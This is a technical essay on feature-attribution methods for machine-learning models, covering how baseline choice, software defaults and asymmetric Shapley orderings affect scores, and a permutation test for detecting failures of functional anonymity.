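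Column averages avoid such extremes, but whether they give every feature the same baseline value depends on the units. Suppose the mean age is 40 and the mean income, in thousands, is 50. The mean baseline is then (40, 50), which has a different value for each feature. But analysts often standardise a table first, by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both means are then zero, so the same baseline becomes (0, 0), with one value for both features.

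Standardising doesn't change the scores. Let the model add age and income, and take a borrower with the values (60, 60). Replacing age with its mean lowers the output by 20 and replacing income lowers it by 10, so occlusion gives (20, 10). Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients agree, because the model is additive. In standardised units the borrower is (2, 0.5), and the model has to convert back before adding:

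g(z) = (40 + 10z_1) + (50 + 20z_2)

Setting z_1 to zero lowers the output by 10 × 2 = 20, and setting z_2 to zero lowers it by 20 × 0.5 = 10.

In raw units, these scores violate functional symmetry because the two features play the same role and both equal 60, but one gets twice the score of the other. In standardised units, the scores don't violate it, because the model g is not symmetric and the two values differ.

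Moving the columns also changes the scores in raw units but not in standardised units. If income moves to the first column in raw units, the fixed baseline replaces it with 40, and income's score rises from 10 to 20. In standardised units, the baseline replaces income with 0, which the adjusted model converts to 50 using income's mean and standard deviation, so income still scores 10.

Functional anonymity therefore depends on the features' units. It is also easy to obtain for tabular data, because subtracting any fixed baseline from the columns makes the new baseline all zeros, and methods with affine scale invariance keep the same scores. The property is more meaningful when the features already share a scale, as do the pixels of a greyscale photograph. Twelve monthly balances of one account also share a scale, so using different baseline values for January and June needs a reason.

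The scores do change if someone rescales the data but leaves the baseline at zero. Suppose ages run from 20 to 80 and incomes from 10 to 110, and consider the same borrower.

| Units | What zero means (age, income) | Scores (age, income) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | (0, 0) | (60, 60) |
| Standardised | (40, 50) | (20, 10) |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | (20, 10) | (40, 50) |

Every row uses zero as the baseline for every feature, but the features receive equal attribution in the first row, age receives the most in the second, and income receives the most in the third.

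Using each feature's average as its baseline also has problems. If 30% of applicants own a home, the mean of that yes-or-no column is 0.3, a value no applicant can have. Sarpong and Commey warn that a mean baseline can be highly atypical even when it lies close to the data.

### Features that already match the baseline

All three methods give a score of zero to a feature that already has its baseline value. Suppose x_i = b_i.

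- Occlusion replaces x_i with an identical value, so the output stays the same.
- In baseline Shapley, adding feature i to a coalition doesn't change the model's input, so every marginal contribution is zero.
- Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by x_i − b_i, which is zero.

A black baseline therefore gives black pixels no credit. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with a photograph of a killer whale that the image classifier Inception V4 recognised correctly. Integrated gradients did not highlight the black parts of the whale.

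A model with two pixels makes the effect easy to calculate. Let brightness run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the model detect a dark pixel next to a bright one:

f(x) = (1 − x_1)x_2

At the input (0, 1), the output is 1.

| Baseline | Occlusion | Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| White (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.375, 0.375) |

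The model's output depends on both pixels, but a black baseline gives all the credit to the white pixel and a white baseline gives it all to the black one. Every method in the table is anonymous because each uses the same baseline value for every feature. This prevents a method from favouring a feature because of its column, but the method can still favour one colour over another. A grey baseline doesn't solve this, since grey pixels would then score zero.

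### Baselines for images and text

A baseline computed from the image itself can avoid matching any of its pixels. The maximum-distance baseline, one of several that Sturmfels and colleagues compare, replaces each pixel with the allowed value furthest from its own, so dark pixels become white and bright pixels become black. But the result is a high-contrast negative in which the object may still be easy to recognise, so it represents missing information poorly.

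A blurred copy of the image hides detail intuitively. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of that pixel and its neighbours. In a smooth patch of sky, this average is almost the same as the original pixel, so the pixel scores close to zero. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that blurring therefore favours edges and fine texture.

Both baselines usually have unequal entries, but only blurring breaks functional anonymity. Write B(x) for the baseline that a rule computes from the input x. For a fixed baseline the condition was πb = b, and for a computed one it becomes

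B(πx) = πB(x).

Shuffling the pixels must shuffle the baseline in the same way. The maximum-distance rule meets this condition because each pixel's replacement depends only on that pixel's value. Filling a greyscale image with its average brightness also meets it, since shuffling doesn't change the average. Blurring fails because shuffling gives pixels new neighbours. This may not be a strong objection to blurring, because the arrangement of pixels in a photograph is meaningful.

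More realistic replacements can bring back the problem of baseline values that match the original ones. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) discusses a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a generative model fills in the deleted background, it will probably generate more snow. The classifier's output then barely changes, so the snow looks unimportant.

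For text, the natural counterpart of a single colour is a single mask token, a placeholder that replaces every hidden word, so all words share the same baseline. The text tool in the SHAP Python library has an option to merge neighbouring masked words into one token. With this option, the model's input depends on which hidden words are next to each other, so the removal operator is no longer anonymous.

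A baseline can also be chosen by the model's output instead of the baseline's appearance. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline whose prediction is close to zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) object in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* that several baselines can meet this condition. Their example is a cubic in one variable that equals zero at 1, 2 and 3. With only one feature, the choice among these three baselines doesn't affect the attribution, because Completeness gives that feature the whole change in output, which is the same from each baseline.

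The objection does hold with two features. The product x_1x_2 is zero at the baselines (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2), but these baselines lead to different scores at (2, 2), as we have already seen.

### What the software does by default

Many people never choose a baseline, so the default matters. Captum, Meta's open-source library for explaining PyTorch models, uses zero for every input when the user supplies no baseline, according to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation. The *Shapley Value Sampling* page gives the same default for both sampled and exact Shapley values. The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists zero as the usual baseline for occlusion and feature ablation too.

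*Integrated Gradients* in Xplique, the library Picard and colleagues used for their experiments, also starts from a baseline of 0.0. Google Cloud defaults to zero, which it describes as black for images, and offers a blurred copy of the image as an option.

These defaults give every feature the same baseline value only in the units that the model receives. Many image pipelines subtract an average colour from a photograph before passing it to the network, so zero stands for that colour instead of black. With the usual averages for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a baseline of zero in every channel corresponds to about 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue in the original photograph.

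SHAP takes a different approach. For its general-purpose explainer, the user must supply a background dataset, and the software replaces missing features with values from that dataset. If the background consists only of zeros, a missing feature becomes zero. The other SHAP tools differ by type of data:

- **Tables:** the standard masking tool averages over the background data, using at most 100 rows unless the user raises the limit.
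- **Decision trees:** the default uses background data if the user provides any. Otherwise it relies on training counts stored in the trees.
- **Images:** there is no default, so the user has to choose a fixed array, blurring or inpainting, which fills in the hidden region.
- **Text:** the default is the mask token of the software that splits the text into words, or an ellipsis if it has none.

Two analysts who accept the usual settings can therefore get different guarantees. Captum's default baseline of zeros makes baseline Shapley anonymous in the model's units, but SHAP's background data generally don't, because the columns of a real table are rarely exchangeable. One R implementation of SHAP normally uses a sample of rows, but its page on RDocumentation suggests a single row of identical values when the data have a natural "off" value, as images of handwritten digits do.

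### How much the choice changes the results

Picard and colleagues tested how baselines affect the comparison of attribution methods. They varied the replacement values in the deletion test, where a faster fall in the model's output means a better ranking. They kept each attribution method at its default settings, so the attribution scores stayed the same.

The first experiment covered more than 15 methods on a ResNet50 network, with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. A larger comparison used 14,000 explanations and 11 kinds of replacement, including zeros, random noise, average colours and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed substantially depending on which replacement was used. The ranking was just as unstable for a Vision Transformer, in a test of 6,000 explanations with nine replacements.

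The insertion test works in reverse, starting from an image made entirely of replacement values and restoring the highest-scoring pixels first. Its rankings were steadier for ResNet50, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data. The stability may therefore reflect how the network handles such images more than the quality of the explanations.

A linear model shows why the deletion ranking changes. Let f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 at the input (1, 5), where the output is 8. If deletion sets features to zero, removing feature 2 first gives outputs of 3 and then 0, while removing feature 1 first gives 5 and then 0. The best ranking puts feature 2 first because its weight times its value is 5, compared with 3 for feature 1.

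If deletion instead adds noise that lowers a feature by ½ on average, removing feature 1 first gives average outputs of 6.5 and then 6, while removing feature 2 first gives 7.5 and then 6. Feature 1 should now rank first, because only the weights matter. With a baseline of zeros, occlusion and integrated gradients still rank feature 2 first, whereas saliency, which scores features by the model's slope alone, ranks feature 1 first.

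Picard and colleagues prove the general result for replacing features with zeros and state a similar one for noise. But their noise lies between 0 and 1, so it raises each feature on average. Under that noise, putting the largest weight first gives the worst deletion score. Their conclusion about saliency holds only for noise that lowers the features, but they are still right that the best ranking depends on what replaces them.

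The linear case also reveals a bias in such tests. If deletion replaces x_i with b_i and feature i has weight w_i, the output falls by

w_i(x_i − b_i).

This is the score that occlusion, baseline Shapley and integrated gradients give with baseline b. For a linear model, no ranking can beat the one these methods produce when they use the test's own baseline. This is consistent with the reversal Schut and colleagues found when they calculated scores with a black baseline but deleted pixels by turning them white.

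Other experiments varied the baseline of the attribution method itself. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses 500 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet18 network to compare ordinary integrated gradients with two variants that follow different paths. The measure is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Method | Zeros | Average colour | Blurred copy |
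|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided variant | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral variant | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Integrated gradients scores nearly twice as high with the blurred copy as with zeros, and moves from last place to second. The guided variant ranks first with the average colour but last with the blurred copy. Each of the three methods does best with a different baseline. A baseline of zero for every feature is the worst choice for two of the methods and the best for the third.

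Sturmfels and colleagues found in 2020 that the best-performing baseline could depend on the test. They used integrated gradients to explain Inception V4's predictions for 1,000 correctly classified photographs, then removed the highest-scoring pixels. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did as well as these when the test removed pixels by blurring them. The researchers declined to name a best baseline, partly because nobody knows what a correct explanation of such a network looks like.

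Picard and colleagues looked for a better replacement for these tests, one that removes information without making the image too unlike the training data. None of the standard options did both, and the network even assigned a class with high confidence to several supposedly blank images. They instead searched for an image that produces no activity in the layer just before the network's output. This gave a better trade-off between the two aims, but the resulting images looked very different for different networks. They also varied from pixel to pixel, so an image that produces no activity in that layer need not have the same value everywhere.

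### Choosing a baseline to fit the question

Some of these differences are legitimate, because changing the baseline can change what the scores measure. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes this point with the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that behave like very simplified weather. Under Completeness the scores add up to f(x) − f(b), so "changing the baseline changes the question being answered". With a baseline close to the current state, for instance, the scores measure how the forecast depends on small, realistic departures from that state.

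The most informative baseline often has different values for different features. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) uses a recording taken at rest as the baseline for a heart recording. The resting recording has peaks and flat stretches, while a baseline with the same value throughout would be a flat line, which is what a stopped heart produces. *FRInGe* (2026) cites a similar finding from particle physics, where averaging over baselines taken from background events gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zeros.

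A worked version of the loan baseline from *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, which matches the applicant on features that can't change, shows what an unequal baseline can add. Suppose a lender computes

f = age × (income − debt) / 100

with income and debt in thousands. The applicant is 30, earns 40 and owes 20, which gives a score of 6. A typical successful applicant is 50, earns 60 and owes 10, which gives 25. The table compares two baselines, using baseline Shapley.

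| Baseline (age, income, debt) | Age | Income | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful applicant (50, 60, 10) | −7 | −8 | −4 | −19 |
| Same, but with the applicant's own age (30, 60, 10) | 0 | −6 | −3 | −9 |

The second row is more useful to the applicant. Increasing income from 40 to 60 at the age of 30 would raise the lender's score from 6 to 12, a gain of 6. Reducing debt from 20 to 10 would raise it from 6 to 9, a gain of 3. Doing both would add 9. The first row overstates what either change would achieve, because its values for income and debt are partly calculated at the age of 50.

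This baseline's age entry changes with each applicant while its other entries stay fixed, so no single way of standardising the features makes all the entries equal for every applicant.

The same baseline would mislead someone checking the model for age discrimination. Age would score zero for every applicant, even though the lender's formula multiplies by it.

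## When should a method treat features differently on purpose?

A deliberately unequal baseline can make an explanation more useful, as it did for the loan applicant, and so can unequal aggregation weights. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all n! orders in which the features could enter, weighting each order equally. An analyst who knows that one feature causes another might want to give some orders more weight.

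A random-order value allows this. Choose a weight w(r) for each order r, with no negative weights and a total of 1. Feature i then scores

φ_i(v) = Σ_r w(r) · [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)]

where B is the set of features that enter before i in the order r. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, brought these values from game theory to machine learning.

Three of the four usual axioms still hold: the scores add up to v(N), they are linear, and a player who never changes any worth scores zero. Frye and colleagues state that only random-order values satisfy all three, but this needs the further condition that a player who never lowers any worth can't score below zero. Without it, weights of 2 and −1 on the two orders of two players would also satisfy the axioms.

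Symmetry and game anonymity usually fail when the weights are unequal. (There are exceptions. With four players, averaging over only the 12 orders that an even number of swaps can produce still gives the Shapley value.)

For example, let X_1 be a fair coin that lands on +1 or −1, and let X_2 always equal X_1. The model is f(x) = x_1 and the input is (1, 1). Under conditional removal, keeping either feature reveals the other, so the output is 1 if we keep at least one feature and 0 otherwise. The feature we add first therefore gets all the credit.

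| Orders used | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both, equally (Shapley) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Feature 1 first | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 first | 0 | 1 |

These two columns are exchangeable, so any failure of anonymity must come from the weights. If the model changes from x_1 to x_2, every coalition keeps its worth, and the rule "feature 1 first" gives (1, 0) again, although anonymity requires (0, 1).

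With joint draws, the scores would be (1, 0) in either order, because each feature of an additive model contributes the same amount whenever it enters. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), which recommends asymmetric Shapley values for measuring gene importance, treats the symmetric and asymmetric versions as identical whenever removal ignores the dependence between features, but the two differ when features interact. For two independent coins and the model x_1x_2, letting feature 1 enter first gives (0, 1) at the input (1, 1), while the Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2).

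### Is the Symmetry axiom redundant?

Nobody could give up Symmetry alone if the other axioms already implied it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee claimed that they do. Their Theorem 1 states that only the Shapley value satisfies three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the scores, plus the output with no features present, add up to the prediction.
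- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input scores zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whichever other features are present, its score does not fall.

They based this on a theorem by Young that also includes Symmetry, which they called redundant in their setting.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* gives a counterexample. The model is x_1x_2x_3, the input is (1, 1, 1), and in the data each feature independently equals 1 with a small probability ε and 0 otherwise. The expected output is ε³ with no features kept, ε² with one, ε with two and 1 with all three. Adding the features in the order 1, 2, 3 therefore gives the scores

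(ε² − ε³, ε − ε², 1 − ε).

If ε = 0.01, these are about 0.0001, 0.0099 and 0.99, so the last feature gets nearly all the credit. The Shapley value gives each feature about 1/3.

Scoring features in a fixed order meets all three of Lundberg and Lee's conditions. The scores add up correctly, and the missingness condition holds because no feature is missing from the input. The method is also consistent, because each feature's score is one of its marginal contributions, so the score can't fall if all of them rise or stay the same.

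In *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, Fisher proves that any weighting of the orders satisfies the three properties, and traces the error to a line in Lundberg and Lee's proof. The line assumes game anonymity, which means that the names of the features can't affect their scores. Game anonymity implies Symmetry, so the proof assumes more than the axiom it was meant to make unnecessary. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) also gives a counterexample, which shows that Symmetry is not redundant, and proves that the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies the three properties and Symmetry.

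### Causes before effects

Frye and colleagues object to Symmetry because it divides credit equally between features that carry the same information. If feature 1 in the coin example causes feature 2, they argue, we might want to give feature 1 all the credit. Their main rule uses only the orders in which every known cause enters before its effects, and weights those orders equally.

The rule works with partial knowledge of causes. If a lender knows only that age affects income, three of the six orders of age, income and debt remain, each with a weight of 1/3. If the lender knows nothing about causes, all six remain and the scores are the ordinary Shapley values. A second rule puts effects before their causes, so a cause gets credit only for what its effects don't already reveal.

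Both rules treat features unequally because of their places in a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, not because of their column numbers. If we relabel the graph along with the model, the input and any reference data, each score moves with its feature. The scores fail anonymity only if we leave the graph fixed, just as they do when we leave an unequal baseline fixed.

Besides causation, the order in which analysts usually learn the features can be a reason to favour some orders. Fisher imagines an analyst who estimates the probability that a health worker has COVID-19. The estimate is 0.10 with no information, 0.20 given a fever, 0.96 given a positive swab, and 0.99 given both. The fever adds 0.10 if the analyst learns of it first but only 0.03 after the swab. If clinics nearly always check for fever first, giving both orders the same weight understates how useful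 that check is in practice.

### What the experiments found

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. It was right about 85% of the time, compared with 76% for always giving the more common answer. They used only the orders in which age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, which is one in every 495 possible orders. They then averaged the scores over many people, so each feature's score is its share of the model's accuracy.

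Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric score of any feature, about 3% of the accuracy. It helps to predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, and because it enters first, it gets the credit for the information it shares with them. The large score does not show that the network uses sex directly, since a feature can get all the credit even when the model does not use it, as in the coin example.

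The second experiment used the opposite rule to look for discrimination in simulated college admissions. In one dataset, the college admitted 62% of men and 38% of women, but only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the other, men were also more likely to have a referral, which improved their chances but did not appear in the data. (The formulas in the paper's appendix make the department that most women chose the easier one, which must be a slip.)

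The networks took gender, department and test score as inputs. Frye and colleagues added department before gender, so that gender got credit only for what department did not explain. Gender's score was zero for the first dataset and clearly positive for the second. Ordinary Shapley values can't separate the two cases in this way, because they generally give gender a nonzero score in both.

The third experiment was on a network that detects epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, recorded as 178 measurements. When the measurements entered in time order, their scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25. The ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of 10 over the whole recording.

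This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The asymmetric scores used conditional removal and the ordinary ones did not, so some of the difference may come from the removal rule. Each recording is also an arbitrary snapshot of continuous activity, so the first 25 measurements are not special and score highly because they enter first.

The time order does give the scores a precise meaning. The sum of the first t scores should equal the accuracy gained from the first t measurements alone. Frye and colleagues checked this by training a separate network for each t, and the accuracies closely matched the sums.

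### When the later feature gets the credit

Letting causes enter first is supposed to favour them, but it can do the reverse. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, give an example with the target

T = (2X_1 + 2X_2)²

where X_1 and X_2 are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. They score each feature by how much of the target's variance it explains. The total variance is 128. Feature 1 explains 32 if it enters first, which leaves 96 for feature 2. The later feature gets three times as much credit, although the two play identical roles.

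The same can happen when feature 1 really does cause feature 2. Let X_2 = X_1 + 2Y, where Y is independent noise with the same distribution as X_1, and let T = (X_1 + X_2)². Substituting for X_2 gives T = (2X_1 + 2Y)², so the root cause again gets 32 and its effect gets 96.

Two features can overlap, carrying some of the same information, or complement each other, carrying more information together than separately. When features are added one at a time, the first gets the credit for an overlap, and the last gets the credit for a joint effect. The argument for adding causes first covers only overlaps.

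Kelen and colleagues found the problem in data on violent crime in 2,215 American communities. The share of residents aged 12 to 29 explains 7.58% of the variance in crime rates, and the share of men who have never married explains 9.22%. Although the two variables are strongly correlated, together they explain 22.70%, more than the sum of their separate shares. If the age variable enters first, it scores 7.58% and the marriage variable scores 15.12%, well above what it explains alone.

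Their remedy is to use an additive model, which has a separate term for each feature and so can't represent most joint effects. Fitted to the same two variables, the best additive model explains 10.83% of the variance, and the marriage variable's score falls to 3.25%. Kelen and colleagues prove two results for the best possible additive model:

- If two features are independent, their scores don't depend on which enters first.
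- If the terms for two features are not negatively correlated, the later feature never scores more than it would alone.

The condition in the second result is necessary. Suppose A is the target, B is independent noise with the same variance, and the features are 0.1A + B and 0.1A − B. Five times their sum is A, so the best model is additive. But each feature alone is almost pure noise, so the first one added explains about 1% of the variance and the second accounts for the other 99%. Kelen and colleagues consider this case unnatural and did not find one like it in their datasets.

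However, additive models can be much less accurate. On air-quality data from five Chinese cities, the additive model left 83% of the variance unexplained, compared with 63% for an unrestricted model. The gap was much smaller, 47% compared with 44%, on data from a mobile phone network, where each term in the additive model covered a group of related features.

Kelen and colleagues conclude that asymmetric Shapley values generally work well but are not always reliable for finding root causes. One can still defend the scores of 32 and 96 as correct measures of how much each feature adds to what the earlier ones have already explained, but they don't rank the causes by importance.

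### When the target causes the features

A model often predicts a cause from its effects, as when a doctor infers a disease from a test result. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Glucose depends on both breakfast and diabetes:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Here, diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 and is unrelated to diabetes. But once we know the glucose level, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because it could also explain a high reading. Ordinary Shapley values with conditional removal therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, which a reader could mistake for a health benefit.

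For a patient with a glucose reading of 140 after a carbohydrate intake of 100, the probability of diabetes is about 0.02, which is 0.13 below average.

| Method | Carbohydrates | Glucose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −0.30 | 0.17 | −0.13 |
| Asymmetric, carbohydrates first | 0 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The asymmetric scores make sense here. Knowing about the breakfast alone doesn't change the probability of diabetes, so breakfast scores zero. After this breakfast, the average reading is 125 without diabetes and 165 with it, so a reading of 140 is evidence against the disease.

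Martin and Haufe's objection concerns features linked to the target through an intermediate feature M. If X causes M and M causes the target, X enters first and gets credit for everything it reveals about the target. If instead the target causes M and M causes X, M has to enter first. Once M is known, X reveals nothing more about the target, so X scores zero even if it predicts the target just as well as in the first case.

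Martin and Haufe call this inconsistent. But the original method explains a model's output, which is always an effect of the features, and they had to adapt it to explain the target itself. The zero is also defensible, because in the second case X is only an indirect sign of something that M shows more directly. But the zero would mislead someone who wants to know whether X is associated with the target at all.

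Their own method, cc-Shapley, keeps the Shapley weights but observes the value of the feature being scored and sets the others by intervention, as an experimenter would. A glucose level set this way gives no evidence of what caused it, so breakfast no longer looks protective. A feature always scores zero if the causal graph implies that it is independent of the target.

The drawback is that the scores no longer come from a coalition game and generally don't add up to the change in the prediction. In the table, they total 0.17 for a patient whose probability of diabetes is 0.13 below average. The method also needs a full causal graph, whereas asymmetric Shapley values can use whatever part of the graph is known.

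### The cost of computing the scores

Restricting the orders can make the calculation easier. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) studies data in which one feature influences all the others, and the others are independent of one another once we know its value. For such data, computing ordinary Shapley values with conditional removal is #P-hard even for some models that use only one feature, so an efficient algorithm almost certainly doesn't exist.

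Companeetz and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm for asymmetric Shapley values exists for a class of models exactly when one exists for ordinary Shapley values with independent features. The influential feature enters first in every allowed order, and fixing its value makes the remaining features independent, which leaves an ordinary Shapley calculation. Decision trees have efficient algorithms for both calculations.

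For other causal graphs, Kelen and colleagues use the fact that a feature's contribution depends on which features come before it but not on their order, so they need only one model for each set of features that can come first. The causal graph for the mobile phone data allows 1,134 orders of the ten feature groups, but they had to train only 62 models.

Companeetz and colleagues give an exact algorithm for graphs in which one feature is the ultimate cause of all the others and each of the others has one direct cause. Its running time depends on the number of distinct sets of features that can precede a given feature. A simplified version of Child, a standard test network, has about 741 billion allowed orders but only about 2,003 such sets per feature on average, and finding all the sets took less than a second.

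The number of sets can still grow exponentially when many features have no causal link to one another. In that case, one can sample allowed orders at random instead. On Child, 1,000 sampled orders gave an average error of about 8%.

These experiments used the same network to generate the data and to choose the orders. An analyst working with real data has to get the causal graph from another source, and the arrows in a statistical network need not point from causes to effects. Frye and colleagues advise asking a domain expert to verify any causal relationships first, because wrong ones would cancel the method's benefits.

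## How can a failure of anonymity be detected and repaired in practice?

The definition of functional anonymity also works as a test. Gevaert and Saeys describe the relabelled model πf as a function that undoes the reordering and then computes f, so a programmer can write it in a line or two without retraining the model. Given a method, a model f, an input x and a baseline b, the test goes as follows.

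1. Compute the scores for f at x.
2. Choose a permutation π and reorder the input, so that position i holds x_π(i).
3. Wrap the model in a function that puts the entries back in their original order and then calls f. The wrapped model must give the original prediction at the reordered input.
4. Compute the scores for the wrapped model at the reordered input, with the baseline left as it was.
5. Return each score to its feature. The score at position i belongs to feature π(i).
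6. Record the largest difference from the original scores.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with the baseline reordered in the same way as the input.

For example, we can apply occlusion to f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3 at the input (10, 10, 10), with the baseline (0, 3, 6) and π = (2, 3, 1).

| Run | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Reordered, baseline fixed | 4 | 20 | 21 |
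| Reordered, baseline reordered too | 10 | 14 | 12 |

The largest difference is 9 with the baseline fixed and 0 with it reordered. Together, the two runs narrow down the cause.

| Baseline fixed | Baseline reordered | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Scores match | Scores match | No failure found |
| Scores differ | Scores match | Features have different baseline values |
| Scores differ | Scores differ | Column position affects the scores in some other way |
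| Scores match | Scores differ | The software applies one entry of the baseline to every feature |

If the method draws replacement values from a dataset, its columns take the place of the baseline in both runs.

When both runs fail, the baseline may still be part of the problem. Setting all its entries to the same value and rerunning the test shows how much of the difference remains. The remaining difference may be a bug or a deliberate design choice. For instance, the spectral variant of integrated gradients chooses its path using a matrix decomposition that depends on which pixels share a row or column. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* proves that if we rotate the image and baseline by 90 degrees, the scores rotate with them, provided that the rotation doesn't affect the model's predictions. An arbitrary shuffle breaks up the rows and columns, so it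 can change the scores even when all baseline entries are equal.

If only the fixed run fails, swapping two columns at a time helps locate the problem. If a swap changes a score, the two swapped features have different baseline values.

Passing the test once proves little, so the test should cover several inputs and permutations. At least one permutation should cycle three or more features, because a program that confuses π with its inverse still works on swaps, which are their own inverses. Occlusion with a baseline of zeros has to pass, so it is a good way to check the test itself.

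### Failures and noise

Even an anonymous method rarely gives a difference of exactly zero, because computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, measured how unequally several methods scored interchangeable parts of a molecule. The asymmetry was about 0.000000002 for gradient-based methods, which is rounding error, and between 0.14 and 0.17 for GNNExplainer, which finds its scores by optimisation.

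Shapley values estimated from random orders have much larger errors. For the function x_1x_2 at (2, 2) with a baseline of zeros, each sampled order gives feature 1 a score of either 0 or 4. The average over 100 orders has a standard error of 0.2, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.28. A difference of 0.3 after relabelling is therefore no evidence of a failure.

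With the baseline (0, 1), swapping the columns while keeping the baseline fixed changes feature 1's true score from 3 to 1. The standard error of the difference is now about 0.14, so 100 orders are more than enough to detect this change. In less obvious cases, we can use more orders. Using four times as many halves the standard error but doesn't change the size of a true failure.

Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem, because the seed determines the order of the columns, and after relabelling the columns hold different features. Suppose we sample one order, and it adds column 1 first. For x_1x_2 with a baseline of zeros, the scores are (0, 4) before we swap the columns and (4, 0) after, once we return the scores to their features. This difference of 4 will appear on every run, although its only cause is that we sampled too few orders.

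We can avoid this by using many different seeds, or by translating each sampled order so that the same features enter in the same sequence in both runs. With translated orders, an anonymous method gives each feature the same score in both runs, apart from rounding error. For a model with ten features, we can avoid sampling, because the exact Shapley values need only 2^10 = 1,024 model outputs.

### A failure that comes from the code

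Deep SHAP is a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. It applies the Shapley value one layer at a time instead of to the whole network, so its scores can depend on how the network carries out a calculation. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* illustrates this with the model x_1x_2x_3, where all the inputs are 1 and all the baseline values are 0.

Suppose the network multiplies x_1 by x_2 and then multiplies the result by x_3. Deep SHAP divides the output equally between x_3 and the product x_1x_2, then divides the product's half equally between x_1 and x_2. So x_3 gets 1/2, and x_1 and x_2 get 1/4 each. If the network multiplies x_2 by x_3 first, x_1 gets 1/2 instead.

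| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SHAP, x_1x_2 computed first | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Deep SHAP, x_2x_3 computed first | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Baseline Shapley, either network | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The relabelling test does not detect this failure. The wrapper calls the same network, which multiplies the same two features first whichever columns they are in, so each feature keeps its score. Functional anonymity assumes that the scores depend only on the function f, but Deep SHAP's scores also depend on the code that computes f.

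Because this model is symmetric, we can detect the failure by giving the reordered input to the original network without the wrapper. Swapping features 1 and 3 leaves the input (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so the scores for the original network are again (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). Swapping the scores for features 1 and 3 back gives (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which doesn't match the original scores. For a model without symmetries, we can compare two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

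Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, in *Do Explanations Explain?*, argue that axioms need experimental tests because a proof about a method may not hold for its implementation. They generated 1,000 images, each with two patches on a background of random noise. One patch activated a chosen output of an image classifier, and the other had almost no effect on that output. On a scale where 0 means the irrelevant patch got no credit, Deep SHAP scored 1.03, the worst of nine methods. Integrated gradients scored 0.534, but this doesn't contradict its axioms, because the patch was irrelevant when fully present or fully absent and integrated gradients also uses the values in between.

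Khakzar and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing symmetry. Either of two patches was enough to produce the same output, and they measured how strongly the patches' scores correlated across images. The correlation was 0.221 for Deep SHAP and 0.212 for integrated gradients, where higher is better. However, a high correlation wouldn't establish equal treatment, since a method that always gave one patch twice as much credit as the other would have a correlation of 1.

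### Measurements on symmetric models

Crabbé and van der Schaar also test methods without a wrapper, because their models are symmetric. They compare the scores for a transformed input with the original scores after the same transformation, using cosine similarity averaged over the transformations. The similarity is 1 when the two sets of scores are proportional.

Their tests covered 1,000 heart recordings shifted in time, 433 molecules with their atoms renumbered, 1,000 three-dimensional objects with their points reordered, and several sets of images and film reviews. For the molecules and objects, they sampled 50 permutations per example because there were too many to try them all. By their formula, the chance that this sampling shifts the average by 0.02 or more is below 0.01% for the 1,000 objects and at most about 2.6% for the 433 molecules.

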